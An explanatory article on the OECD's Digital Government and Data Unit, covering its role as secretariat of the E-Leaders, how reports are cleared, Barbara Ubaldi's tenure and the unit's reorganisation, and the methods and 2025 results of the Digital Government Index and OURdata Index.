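# The OECD's Digital Government and Data Unit: Secretariat of the E-Leaders

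## What the unit does for the E-Leaders and where it fits in the OECD

The Digital Government and Data Unit is a team of policy analysts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body through which 38 member countries compare their policies and agree on common standards. The team works on governments' own use of digital technology and data, including online services, digital identity, open data and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. It is the secretariat of the E-Leaders, a group of officials who run digital government policy in their countries. It prepares their meetings, collects data from their governments and drafts the reports they comment on. From 2024 on, it appears in OECD documents as the Digital Government Unit.

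Governments, rather than the unit, decide whether to publish most of what the unit writes. Distinguishing between two hierarchies helps show which governments decide and when.

### Governments on one ladder, staff on the other

The OECD's highest body of government representatives is the Council, where every member country has a seat. Article 9 of the OECD's founding Convention, reprinted in the *Directory of Bodies* (OECD, 2010), allows the Council to create whatever subsidiary bodies the organisation needs. Those bodies set up their own working parties and expert groups. The Council created the Public Governance Committee (PGC), which began as a committee on technical assistance, became the Public Management Committee in 1989 and took its present name in 2004. The OECD's *Participation Plan* (2025) for the Committee lists nine bodies directly beneath it, covering subjects such as procurement,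 public employment and corruption. One of the nine is the E-Leaders, formally the Working Party of Senior Digital Government Officials.

OECD staff work in directorates under the Secretary-General. Directorates contain divisions, and some divisions contain units. The Digital Government and Data Unit is in the Public Governance Directorate (GOV). In documents from 2024 to early 2026, it was part of GOV's Innovative, Digital and Open Government Division (INDIGO). By June 2026, a different division, Government Performance and Indicators (GIP), was preparing the main report in this area.

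| Governments | Staff who serve them | What the governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Secretary-General | Adopts OECD Recommendations |
| Public Governance Committee | Public Governance Directorate | Approves reports and releases them |
| E-Leaders | The unit | Comment on drafts, compare national experience |

(An OECD Recommendation is a standard without legal force that adhering countries are nonetheless expected to follow.)

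In November 2025, the OECD's database entry for the PGC showed no mandate later than the one the Council revised in May 2021, which ran until 31 December 2024. The Committee was still approving reports in June 2026, so the Council most likely renewed the mandate and nobody updated the entry. Individual OECD directorates maintain the database.

The best picture of the secretariat's day-to-day work comes from a report that the OECD (2024) sent to its Council on how countries were carrying out the 2014 Recommendation on Digital Government Strategies. To prepare it, the staff drew on a survey that 39 countries had answered, sorted 124 national cases under the Recommendation's provisions and wrote three drafts. Since 2017 they had also developed a general policy framework for digital government, more detailed frameworks on matters such as digital skills and service design, and an index to measure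 progress. The E-Leaders gave input on the index.

Instructions follow the same route as drafts, in reverse. Under the conclusions proposed with that report, the Council would invite the PGC, "through E-Leaders", to keep the indices up to date and report back in five years. The secretariat then has to write the questionnaires.

The unit cannot adopt a standard or approve its own reports, and it has no power over any government. But its staff write the questionnaire and the first draft, and so determine much of what the delegates discuss. This is an inference from how the work runs, since no OECD rule gives the staff that role.

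### The E-Leaders and their meetings

The E-Leaders group started in 2008 and meets every year, according to *OECD E-Leaders*, a page on the New Zealand government's Digital.govt.nz site. New Zealand joined the group in 2013. In 2012 the group, then still called the Network on E-Government, set up a task force of 13 member countries to draft a legal instrument. Delegates discussed the first version in Bern in October 2013. After consultations inside and outside the OECD, the Council adopted the text in July 2014 as the Recommendation on Digital Government Strategies. The Recommendation, which the OECD describes as the first international instrument on digital government, is the clearest example of the group's work leading to more than a report.

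The OECD's *Draft E-Leaders Statement* (2015), prepared for a meeting in Tokyo, describes the members as "the eminent group of senior officials heading national digital government agendas". It says that governments should treat data as an asset of the whole public sector, and that the group would help by building a toolkit for carrying out the Recommendation.

Under the participation plan, eight non-member countries, including Brazil and Ukraine, have participant status in the PGC and all its working parties, and the E-Leaders may invite others, including Uruguay, Serbia and Qatar. Candidates for OECD membership can join all discussions except confidential sessions, but they take no part in decisions. An Expert Group on Open Government Data also works under the E-Leaders and advises on measuring open data policy.

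Frank Leyman of Belgium was chair when the OECD published its long report on AI in government in September 2025. By June 2026, Chris Fechner, head of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, was chair, according to the programme in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Launch of the OECD Digital Government Outlook*.

Fechner's agency had hosted the group at the start of November 2025, together with the open data experts. This seems to be the latest annual meeting with a public account. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) counted 60 E-Leaders and described sessions on data governance, digital identity, measuring the effects of AI and funding digital projects. The secretariat's data provided the background, for instance that only a quarter of OECD countries assess the impact of AI thoroughly, and governments then presented their own cases. Estonia explained how it monitors its "Bürokrat"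 platform, and New Zealand described its policy of moving agencies to public cloud services. The account comes from the host, though, and reports a good deal of consensus and hardly any argument.

The newest development is a smaller body under the E-Leaders, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), which introduced itself in *Governing with agentic AI* on 25 September 2026. Agentic AI means systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human supervision. The group's members come from governments in different parts of the world. They wrote that a shared problem, the technology developing faster than the arrangements for governing it, had brought them together more than any formal mandate.

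### How a report gets cleared

The OECD's *Council Resolution on the Classification and Declassification of Information* (2008) sets the rules on who may release a document. The staff who prepare a text choose its marking. "For Official Use" suits most analyses of members' policies and restricts the text to officials and those they consult. Only a committee that reports directly to the Council, such as the PGC but not the E-Leaders, can remove the marking from texts produced by the bodies beneath it. If the committee cannot agree, the Secretary-General or any member country may take the dispute to the Council.

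*Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (Ubaldi and Zapata, 2024), a paper on governments' use of AI, went through this procedure, according to its acknowledgements. (The longer report of September 2025 has the same main title.) Barbara Ubaldi, then head of the unit, and Ricardo Zapata, a policy analyst, wrote the paper under the supervision of their head of division. The PGC commented on an initial draft in October 2023, and the E-Leaders did so in December 2023. The Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents organised labour at the OECD, also commented. On 11 June 2024 the PGC approved and declassified the paper, and the Secretariat prepared it for publication.

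The parent committee, the PGC, commented on the AI paper before the working party of specialists did. The order is evidently not fixed, because the report on the 2014 Recommendation went to the working party first during the same months. The E-Leaders commented on that report in writing by 3 November 2023 and discussed a second draft on 21 November. The second draft also went to the PGC and the Digital Policy Committee, which handles digital policy for the economy at large. The PGC approved a third draft in writing on 7 March 2024 and sent it to the Council. The AI paper did not need to go to the Council because it did not concern a legal instrument.

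The AI paper also changed after the delegates had commented on it. The E-Leaders read it in December, but the final text, which the PGC approved in June, covers a G7 declaration of March 2024 and the May 2024 revision of the OECD's AI Principles.

This procedure brings expertise to the reports, because the people who comment run the systems in question and can catch a wrong claim about their own country before publication. A government that has allowed a report to be published is also badly placed to dismiss its findings later. Both points are inferences from the procedure, but fairly safe ones.

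The drawbacks of this process are harder to establish, although its speed is easier to check. Eight months, a long time in this field, passed between the PGC's first comments on the paper and its approval, and the paper relied on examples that the OECD had collected in 2023. Drafting, comments and redrafting take up most of that time, and publication follows soon after approval. The PGC cleared the 2025 report on 5 September, according to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*, and Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025) gives 18 September as the date of publication. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) was approved on 8 June and launched on 15 June.

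The other possible drawback is a loss of candour. If governments must approve a text, its authors have a reason to avoid criticising any government by name. Parts of the 2024 paper fit that suspicion. In their opening chapter, Ubaldi and Zapata credit Norway's welfare administration with a chatbot that resolved 80% of enquiries, and praise projects in Nijmegen and Queensland, but they name no country in their sentence on "significant AI failures in the public sector". This is weak evidence, since authors may choose encouraging examples for other reasons. However, the PGC also approved, on 12 February 2026, the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026), part of a series that scores countries by name, so governments evidently accept the publication of low scores. A paragraph about a particular scandal would probably be harder to get approved, though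 nothing in the public documents shows a member striking one out.

The rules also allow publication without formal endorsement. If members agree to make a text public but do not want to adopt it as their own view, a committee can ask the Secretary-General to declassify it. OECD texts can also appear on the Secretary-General's responsibility alone. The annual update on standard-setting (OECD, 2025) appeared this way, with a notice that it need not reflect members' official views. The working group's article on agentic AI has a similar disclaimer, which attributes its views only to its authors. A line about PGC approval at the front of an OECD text means that member governments agreed to its release, which a disclaimer alone does not show, but it does not commit them to act on the contents.

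### The split with the science and technology directorate

The Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (STI), not the unit, handles AI policy for the whole economy and looks after the OECD AI Principles. Member countries adopted the Principles in 2019. They comprise five values for trustworthy AI, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and skills. STI has its own hierarchy of government committees, in which the Digital Policy Committee holds the place that the PGC holds in GOV. Business at OECD's *Digital Policy Committee* lists a Working Party on AI Governance alongside STI's committee.

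Within the OECD's work on AI, GOV covers governments' own use of it, such as a tax office screening returns or a benefits agency running a chatbot. According to Ubaldi and Zapata, this is treated separately because international AI standards, including the Principles, tend to apply to the public sector only indirectly, and a state that uses AI in policing, immigration or welfare can do kinds of harm that call for more specific guidance.

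On 15 September 2026, STI published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), based on interviews with organisations in a range of regions and sectors. Ten days later, the E-Leaders' new working group announced that it would study agentic AI in government, and called its work complementary to what the OECD had already done. It is unclear whether the two efforts will stay distinct, because a ministry that deploys an AI agent faces many of the same problems as a bank.

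STI staff read GOV's work. Karine Perset and Luis Aranda of STI contributed to the 2024 paper. In the 2025 report, the OECD thanked ten STI colleagues by name, along with delegates of the Digital Policy Committee and its project the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. STI also commented on the 2026 Outlook. It is harder to document whether GOV staff read STI's work. An STI team wrote one OECD report with guidance from the European Commission's AI Office. The report's acknowledgements list reviewers from the OECD's trade and employment directorates and from the International Transport Forum, but nobody from GOV. That is only one report, and GOV staff may have read the draft without being acknowledged.

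## Barbara Ubaldi, her successor and the reorganisation of the unit

Barbara Ubaldi, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on AI in government, led the OECD's digital government work from 2010 until at least November 2024. Marco Daglio was running the unit by September 2025, and by June 2026 a different division of GOV was responsible for the work. By August 2026 Ubaldi had a post at the Tony Blair Institute. OECD documents record most of these changes but not the reasons for them.

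### Ubaldi's career

Ubaldi studied political science at LUISS University in Rome, then went to Northeastern University in Boston as a Fulbright scholar in 2000–2001 and took a master's degree in public administration. She spent more than seven years in New York as a programme officer at the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs, according to *Barbara Ubaldi*, a speaker page from the Slovak technology conference ITAPA. There she managed technical co-operation programmes on e-government and wrote online self-assessment tools for administrations.

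Ubaldi joined the OECD as a policy analyst in February 2009. She managed reviews of e-government and worked on broader reviews of public administration in countries including Denmark, Mexico and Egypt. In October 2010 she took charge of the OECD's E-Government Project, which was then part of the Division for Public Sector Reform.

By 2019 Ubaldi was head of a unit for digital government and open data in the same division, and acting head of the division, according to *Barbara Ubaldi*, a page from the British civic technology charity mySociety. She was still, or again, acting head of the division in October 2021, when the OECD listed her at one of its events (OECD's *Barbara Ubaldi* (2021)). Two months later she signed the slides of *Building the foundations for a digitally competent and mature government* (2021) only as head of the Digital Government and Data Unit. While acting head of the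 division, she also oversaw the OECD's work on open government and public sector innovation.

An undated profile by FORUM PA, an Italian organiser of public administration events, gives the fullest description of the post. Ubaldi was responsible for country reviews and for the OECD's two indices in this field, the Digital Government Index and the OURdata Index on open data. She also monitored how countries carried out three OECD Recommendations, on digital government strategies, data sharing and digital identity. Her remit included governments' use of several technologies, including AI.

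Ubaldi has described the E-Leaders as the body that "decides on our actions". She wanted the OECD to be a "do tank" as well as a think tank, meaning that it should give governments toolkits and help them carry out reforms.

### Her views on digital government, data and AI

Most of Ubaldi's public arguments start from the difference between e-government and digital government. Under e-government, an administration puts its existing procedures online. Under digital government, it uses technology and data to redesign those procedures around the people who need them. In Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Digital Governments*, an interview of 16 December 2020, she said that governments that had put paper processes online had in many cases put their inefficiencies online too. (The printed text attaches this criticism to "the latter approach", which would be digital government, but the rest of her answer makes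 clear that she meant the older one.)

To illustrate proactive government, Ubaldi recalled in Eurocities' *From digital government to unbiased decisions based on data, an OECD interview* (2022) that she had tried to rent a car abroad and discovered at the counter that her driving licence had expired. A proactive government, in her sense, would have sent her a text message beforehand.

She argued that technology is seldom what stops governments from doing this. The law may forbid two public registries to share data without a specific agreement, even when they have to combine their records to offer a service. In 2020 she pointed out that ministries in many countries also sell data to one another, so a ministry that shares its data for free loses revenue. She wanted reformers to make a business case to each ministry by showing what it would gain from other ministries' data in return. She also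 wanted leaders to treat data as a resource on a par with staff and budgets.

She was more cautious about new institutions. She said the 2014 Recommendation on Digital Government Strategies calls for co-ordination and leaves countries free to decide how far to centralise. She added that a government data agency can help if it has a clear mandate, money and powers, but that a country is better off without an agency that cannot do its job.

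These opinions are hard to separate from the OECD's. When Japan SPOTLIGHT asked for her "personal views, or OECD views" on what the Recommendation had achieved, Ubaldi cited the OECD's policy framework and the Digital Government Index. She thought they had helped governments stop equating digital reform with moving forms online. That may well be true, but she offered no evidence in the interview, and she was in charge of the index.

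The data risks she emphasised changed somewhat between the two interviews. In 2020 she put privacy first and recommended regulation, consent models like those in Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, and awareness among the civil servants who handle the records. By October 2022 she considered privacy and security important but manageable with mature methods, and thought biased decisions were the more pressing problem. She argued that if an administration's data cover only part of the population, the services it designs from them will fail everyone else. The argument is plausible, but she did not support it with a case in either interview.

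In an interview published by Eurocities on 18 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ubaldi said her heart "suffers a lot" when she hears that governments should accelerate or focus on AI. She thought they should be setting up projects that last and deliver results. She cited a digital leader in one OECD country who had come from the private sector and concluded, after three years in government, that using the technology the state already owned would be a big achievement, before anyone thought about AI. A year later, the PGC was commenting on the first draft of Ubaldi's paper about AI in government.

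She had probably not changed her mind much. In 2020 she had already listed AI as part of the unit's planned work on data ethics, warning that AI has no value without data and that governments must show that their data sets and algorithms are unbiased. Her priorities in November 2024 were also much the same as before. In slides for a network of Latin American officials, *2023 OECD/IDB Digital Government Index LAC* (2024), she presented results for 23 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only 22% had a comprehensive AI strategy for the public sector, and none had an open register of the algorithms it used. Even so, the six "focus areas" she proposed for the region included shared digital infrastructure, data sharing and skills, but not AI. In the region, 48% of countries had systems for exchanging data between public bodies, compared with 85% in the OECD. Given those figures, her order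 of priorities makes sense, since an AI system for checking benefit claims is of little use if it cannot obtain the records.

Ubaldi said in 2020 that automation would eliminate some government posts, but she did not think job losses were inevitable. She said governments should retrain the people in those posts, who know the core business of the public sector.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The table shows who led the work, and in which division, at each date for which there is a usable document.

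| Date | Division | Who led the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Public Sector Reform | Ubaldi, leader of the E-Government Project | ITAPA |
| 2019 | Public Sector Reform | Ubaldi, head of the unit and acting head of division | mySociety |
| December 2020 | Not named | Ubaldi, head of the unit and acting head of division | Japan SPOTLIGHT |
| December 2021 | Open and Innovative Government | Ubaldi, head of the unit | Ubaldi |
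| November 2024 | INDIGO | Ubaldi, head of the unit and deputy head of division | Ubaldi |
| September 2025 | INDIGO, under Carlos Santiso | Marco Daglio, acting head of the unit | OECD |
| February 2026 | INDIGO, under Gillian Dorner (acting) | Daglio, head of the unit | OECD |
| June 2026 | GIP, under Dorner and Valerie Frey (acting head of division) | Daglio, Senior Strategy Advisor | OECD |

Ubaldi signed her slides as head of the unit on 26 November 2024. The acknowledgements of the September 2025 AI report list Daglio as acting head, so the handover most likely took place in the nine months between. They also credit Ubaldi as one of the report's three project managers and list her among the drafters from INDIGO. But acknowledgements cover the whole life of a project, so this does not show that she was still on the staff when the report came out.

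Daglio had worked on digital government at the OECD before Ubaldi arrived. *Marco Daglio*, a profile by the European Institute of Public Administration, lists several policy analyst posts at the OECD between 2005 and 2009, covering digital government, corruption, access to information and open government. Daglio later ran a unit for public service delivery and public engagement, and then the Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, an OECD initiative that advises governments on new ways of working. While running the Observatory, or shortly before, Daglio edited a study of how regulations, budgets, staffing rules and organisational change can leave public bodies room to innovate. Daglio's background is broader than Ubaldi's, with less of it in digital policy.

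By February 2026, Daglio's title no longer included "acting". Gillian Dorner, GOV's Deputy Director, was acting head of INDIGO, the division Santiso had directed in September 2025. The OECD's February paper on the two indices names neither Santiso nor Ubaldi in its acknowledgements.

The larger change was the move to GIP. The *Digital Government Outlook* of June 2026 mentions neither INDIGO nor the unit in its acknowledgements. GOV also seems to have moved open government out of INDIGO. In September 2025 the staff working on open government were in INDIGO, and GOV had a separate division for anti-corruption and integrity. By June 2026 there was a division called Anti-Corruption, Integrity and Open Government.

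The staff changed much less than the organisational names. Felipe González-Zapata, Mario Restuccia, Ricardo Zapata and Marco Beltrán-Navarro wrote the February paper as members of the Digital Government Unit. All four also worked on the June Outlook, which González-Zapata co-ordinated and Daglio supervised. National officials who deal with the secretariat therefore probably kept many of the same contacts. It is unclear from the acknowledgements whether these staff still form a unit and, if so, under what name.

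These documents do not explain the reorganisation either. The OECD's *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026) summarises five years of internal reform for a ministerial meeting in June 2026. It covers pensions, recruitment, office space and a communications overhaul that saved €9.7 million a year, but does not discuss GOV's divisions. Budget pressure may explain the merger of teams, but there is no direct evidence for this.

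Ubaldi's next known post is at the Tony Blair Institute, which was founded by the former British prime minister and advises governments. A copy of the Institute's *Barbara-Chiara Ubaldi* from 28 August 2026 gives her title as Senior Director, Client Engagement & Delivery. She leads its work on applying technology, including AI, in government, and the biography lists the OECD headship as a past job. It gives no starting date or reason for the move, so it is unclear whether Daglio took over because she was leaving.

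### Checking who holds a post

On 5 January 2026, a copy of *Barbara Ubaldi*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site OECD.AI, still listed Ubaldi as head of the unit and deputy head of division. The OECD had named Daglio as acting head in a published report four months earlier.

The report is better evidence than the profile, because OECD staff write acknowledgements for a publication with a known approval date, while a profile can stay online for years without anyone checking it. The profile was probably accurate when the OECD posted it, since the titles match those on Ubaldi's slides of November 2024.

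Conference pages are less reliable still. The World Governments Summit's *Barbara Ubaldi*, from February 2023, calls her "Senior Policy Analyst" in the biography and head of the unit in the list of sessions. In January 2025, two months after she had signed slides as head, the organisers of ICEGOV, a conference on electronic governance, posted a biography with the same opening sentence (ICEGOV's *Barbara Ubaldi* (2025)). Both sets of organisers most likely reused one old text, so their agreement does not confirm her title. The headline of an interview in Japan SPOTLIGHT wrongly called Ubaldi acting head of the whole directorate, but she gave her actual posts in her first answer.

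*Barbara-Chiara Ubaldi*, from the International Growth Centre, an economic research organisation, also repeats her job title in the Tony Blair Institute's own words, so it does not independently confirm the Institute's page. That matters less here because the Institute is describing its own employee.

A missing name is much weaker evidence than a title. The February 2026 acknowledgements cover only the people who worked on one paper about two indices, so a colleague busy with something else would not appear. They are not enough to conclude that Santiso has left the OECD. They would not have been enough for Ubaldi either, whose departure only the Institute's page supports. Similarly, the absence of the unit's name from the Outlook is not enough to conclude that the OECD closed it.

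## How the unit measures and reviews digital government

The unit's main measuring tool, the Digital Government Index (DGI), grew out of a reporting requirement. When the Council adopted the Recommendation on Digital Government Strategies in 2014, it told the PGC to report within three years on how countries were carrying it out, and regularly after that. After the first report, in 2017, the Council encouraged governments to develop indicators, and the unit developed the index in response.

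### From the Recommendation to the framework

The Recommendation has twelve provisions in three groups: openness and engagement, governance and co-ordination, and the capacity to carry out a strategy. The provisions range from protecting privacy to writing a business case before buying a system. By July 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries had adhered to it, according to the OECD's 2024 report to the Council.

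The staff monitored adherence by matching survey questions to each provision. Thirty-seven of the 46 adherents answered the survey. The staff did not send the questionnaire to Morocco, Kazakhstan or Russia, which had also adhered. A country that has done little receives advice and a low published score, but no other penalty.

Three more Recommendations now guide the work, as the OECD notes in its foreword to the 2026 Outlook. They cover data access and sharing (2021), the governance of digital identity (2023) and human-centred public administrative services (2024).

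The index is based on the unit's policy framework, which grew out of its use of the 2014 Recommendation in reviews of individual countries. *The OECD Digital Government Policy Framework* (Ubaldi, 2020) set out six dimensions based on characteristics the unit had identified in those reviews. The E-Leaders had seen the dimensions at their 2018 meeting in Korea. Ubaldi classed the first four in the table below as foundational and the other two, user-driven and proactive government, as transformational. She also distinguished "digital by design" from "digital by default". A government that is digital by default steers people to online services, which can shut out those without internet access or skills. A government that is digital by design uses the same digital processes to support online, counter and telephone services.

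The table follows the OECD's definitions of the dimensions. The percentages show how much each part contributes to a country's total score, according to the annex of the OECD's 2023 index paper.

| Dimension | What the government does | Strategy | Policy levers | Implementation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital by design | Builds technology into policy from the start, under clear leadership | 3.51% | 5.70% | 4.82% | 2.63% |
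| Data-driven public sector | Manages and shares data as a public asset | 3.79% | 5.30% | 6.06% | 1.52% |
| Government as a platform | Gives all agencies common tools, such as digital identity | 3.42% | 4.70% | 7.69% | 0.85% |
| Open by default | Opens data, algorithms and policy making to the public | 1.52% | 3.03% | 9.85% | 2.27% |
| User-driven | Shapes services around people's needs | 3.79% | 3.79% | 3.79% | 5.30% |
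| Proactiveness | Anticipates needs and acts before people apply | 3.33% | 3.33% | 6.67% | 3.33% |

The OECD calls the four columns on the right transversal facets, and they follow the stages of making a policy. A data strategy belongs under strategy, a legal duty to share data under policy levers, a working data exchange under implementation and a check on the quality of data inventories under monitoring.

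### From survey answers to a score

Senior digital government officials in each country answer 94 questions about their central government, producing 155 data points. The staff convert every answer into a number between 0 and 1. Ubaldi and Okubo (2020) explained the rules for the pilot edition in *OECD Digital Government Index (DGI)*. "Yes" earned 1 and "no" earned 0. Where officials could tick several options of equal value, the options split the point, so two ticks out of three earned 0.67. On other questions, more advanced answers earned more, and a blank earned nothing. For the 2023 edition, the staff refined the points for individual answers but kept the overall method.

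A dimension score is the weighted average of the answers in that dimension. The DGI is then the plain average of the six:

DGI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + D5 + D6) / 6

Each dimension therefore counts for one sixth of the total, however many questions it contains, which gives some single questions odd weights. Having a national digital government strategy is worth 0.44% of the total because it shares its dimension with many other items, while having a data protection authority is worth 0.76%.

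A few questions count for much more. The availability of high-value open datasets, such as company registers and weather observations, is worth 3.79% of the score. The use of AI in central government is worth 2.50%, so a government that went from no AI to the full range of uses would gain 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1. The questions on AI strategies, ethical rules, transparency and oversight add up to about 7%, so governing AI counts for more in the index than using it.

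The OECD also uses two items from this survey in the OECD.AI Index, a composite measure of national AI ecosystems that was still forthcoming in February 2026. They cover AI use and whether the government has a strategic approach to cloud infrastructure. Three more items in the index come from the separate survey on open data.

Luxembourg's score shows the arithmetic. The figures below come from the OECD's published country tables, rounded to two decimals.

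| Dimension | Luxembourg 2023 | Luxembourg 2025 | OECD average 2023 | OECD average 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital by design | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Data-driven public sector | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Government as a platform | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Open by default | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| User-driven | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Proactiveness | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
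| DGI | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Luxembourg's six dimension scores for 2025 average 0.66. The country is below the OECD average mainly because of its score for open data and openness. If it had matched the OECD average of 0.59 in that dimension, its overall score would have been 0.69. Data and proactiveness account for about 70% of its gain since 2023.

### The open data index

The OURdata Index covers a narrower subject in more detail, with 670 data points per country. Its three pillars measure whether data are available, whether they are accessible in usable formats, and whether the government supports their re-use. Each pillar score is the simple average of three sub-pillar scores, and the index is the simple average of the pillar scores. Luxembourg scored 0.34, 0.87 and 0.22 on the three pillars, so its index score is 0.48.

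The OECD counts a dataset as available only if it is free, machine-readable and under an open licence. The long list of datasets includes public transport timetables, judicial decisions, air quality readings and the interest declarations of senior officials. Because officials have to report on specific datasets, outsiders can check these answers more easily than most answers in the DGI.

Some of the open data answers also feed into the DGI, but a country can score very differently on the two indices. In 2025 Australia came second in the DGI with 0.88 but scored 0.29 in OURdata, while Poland came third in OURdata with 0.82 but scored 0.56 in the DGI. OURdata is therefore the better guide to open data, since a country with a poor record on it can still score high in the DGI.

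### The 2025 results

Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, the average DGI score of OECD countries rose from 0.61 to 0.70, and the OURdata average rose from 0.48 to 0.53. Korea led the DGI with 0.95, followed by Australia (0.88), Portugal (0.86) and the United Kingdom (0.84). Norway, Estonia, Ireland and Denmark all scored 0.83. In OURdata, France (0.96) and Korea (0.95) were well ahead of Poland.

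Chile improved most in the DGI, from 0.40 to 0.79. Seven countries did not improve, among them Colombia and New Zealand. Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland had no score in 2023, but each scored 0.71 or 0.72 in 2025, so adding them barely affected the average.

Open by default had both the lowest average and the smallest gain. Governments publish more data than before, but only 31% of countries assess the economic impact of open data, and only 11% assess its social impact.

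The Outlook's main conclusion is that governments are better at writing strategies than at carrying them out. The OECD's figures only partly support this. Averaged over the six dimensions, strategy scores rose by about 0.08, policy levers by 0.11 and implementation by 0.10, so implementation is still behind strategy, but by slightly less than before. Monitoring rose by only 0.04 and is the clearest weak point. For example, 89% of countries have ways of estimating digital spending in advance, but only 25% compare costs and benefits after a project ends.

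The OECD's data on digital identity supports its conclusion better. Digital identity strategies exist in 92% of countries, but in twelve of them less than half the population uses digital identity. One problem is that the index counts items such as having a national computer emergency response team as "implementation". Setting up such a team is an achievement, but it does not show that ministries work differently.

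(Readers who want the facet scores should take them from the Outlook's annex. Its main text gives strategy scores "from 0.77 to 0.87", which looks like a rise since 2023 but is the spread across the six dimensions in 2025.)

### How to judge a score

The DGI measures policies and foundations. The OECD states that the index does not measure how far particular services have gone digital or how many people use them. Two questions on digital identity touch on this, one on the share of the population using it and one on the share of services it gives access to, but together they make up about 1.3% of the score. New Zealand's score of 0.48, just below Argentina's 0.49, therefore reflects its strategies, mandates and standards, and does not show whether a New Zealander can easily renew a passport online.

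Other benchmarks are closer to that question. Ubaldi and Okubo describe the United Nations' E-Government Survey, which assesses government websites, telecommunications and human resources, and the European Union's eGovernment Benchmark, which measures the availability and transparency of online services. A country can do well in one of these and badly in the DGI because they measure different things.

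Governments answer the survey, and OECD staff check the answers in two rounds. In the first, they look for contradictions and verify that the evidence fits each question. In the second, they compare answers across sections of the survey. The staff return doubtful answers to the country for clarification and can then amend them, giving their reasons. Each government officially approves its own responses before the staff calculate the results.

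These checks should catch a claimed strategy that does not exist or a law that covers something else. They are less likely to catch a standard that most agencies ignore, because the officials who would report this are often responsible for the standard. None of the published steps includes input from an audit office or a users' group. It seems fair to treat a low score as quite reliable, since few governments would understate their work, and to seek confirmation of a high score from another source.

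The OECD has published several statistical tests of the index. One is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when countries that do well on one question also tend to do well on the others. In 2025 it was at least 0.80 in every dimension. A second test found that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation between the six dimension scores. Both results are good evidence that the questions measure one thing consistently, but not that this thing improves public services. Ubaldi and Okubo acknowledged in 2020 that the link between digital government policies and wider social and economic outcomes still needed empirical research.

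They were more generous about a weak result in the pilot. Open by default had an alpha of 0.67, which is "questionable" on the scale they cited. They called it acceptable and attributed it to the dimension's small number of items, 22. But proactiveness had an alpha of 0.79 with 21 items, so the number of items cannot be the whole explanation. The weak result matters little now, because the alpha for open by default reached 0.80 in 2025.

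In the most useful test for readers, the staff recalculated every country's score with 10,000 random sets of weights for the six dimensions. Fifteen countries stayed above the average in at least 90% of the runs, and 21 stayed below it. It is therefore safe to say that Korea is ahead of Mexico, whichever dimension one cares about most, but the order of Norway, Estonia, Ireland and Denmark means very little. The test varied only the weights, so it does not show how much overly favourable answers from a government would change its score.

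After the pilot, a task force from 14 member countries, Brazil and Singapore sent the staff more than 400 comments in 2021 and asked for more emphasis on implementation and monitoring. The staff largely did as they asked. Judging by the number of items in each dimension, the weight of policy levers fell from about 38% of the score in the pilot to 26% in the revised index, while implementation rose from 32% to 39% and monitoring from 12% to 16%. This made it harder for governments to score well with documents alone. The task force deserves credit for that, since its members were helping to design a test that their own governments would take. The changes also mean that the pilot scores can't be compared with those of 2023 and 2025. Changes to OURdata before its 2023 edition caused the same problem there.

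The 2025 edition of the Outlook covers policies in place between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2024, so it misses anything governments have done since. Its data for Indonesia and Thailand come from another study and end a year earlier. This delay is tolerable for tracking data-sharing laws, which may stand for a decade, but not for tracking the use of AI, which changes faster.

Some of the governments that received scores also helped pay for the work. In the Outlook's acknowledgements, the OECD (2026) thanks Israel, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and Brazil for financial support for the project, which includes both indices. Between the two editions, Israel and Brazil gained about 0.17 each in the DGI, roughly twice the average gain, while the United Kingdom and Slovenia gained slightly less than the average. Slovenia's score, 0.58, remains well below the OECD average. Chile, Portugal and Japan,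 which are not listed as funders, gained more than any of the four. Four countries are too few for a proper test, but these figures show no sign that funding the project improved a country's score.

### Country reviews: the example of Luxembourg

Scores show where a country is weak but seldom why, so the unit also carries out digital government reviews, in which it studies one country and recommends changes. Between the 2017 and 2024 monitoring reports, the unit reviewed thirteen countries that had adhered to the 2014 Recommendation.

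A review begins with a request from the government. Luxembourg's newly created Ministry for Digitalisation commissioned its review in 2021, according to Chronicle.lu. The foreword to the OECD's *Digital Government Review of Luxembourg* lists four areas of work: the governance of digital government, policy levers and digital skills, the use of data, and the design of services. The OECD ran its survey in early 2021. Officials from Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Canada took part as peers, bringing experience of running similar policies. OECD staff compared Luxembourg's policies with the 2014 Recommendation and the 2020 framework, and developed recommendations with the government.

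The OECD published the report in September 2022, on the Secretary-General's responsibility.

The ministry that asked for the review also co-ordinated it and would be affected by the result, which is an obvious weakness. Such a ministry may prefer a finding that it needs more powers to a finding that it has used its existing powers badly. The peers are some protection against this, because they do not answer to the ministry. On the other hand, a ministry is more likely to act on advice that it requested and helped to write.

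The index gives a rough picture of what happened after the review. The 2023 edition covers the period up to October 2022, just after the report came out, and the 2025 edition covers the following two years. Luxembourg's score for data, one of the four areas in the review, rose by 0.23, twice the average gain. Its scores for digital by design and user-driven government, which are closest to the other three areas, rose by less than the average. Its score for openness did not change. Open data was not one of the four areas, although the unit's survey has a separate section on it.

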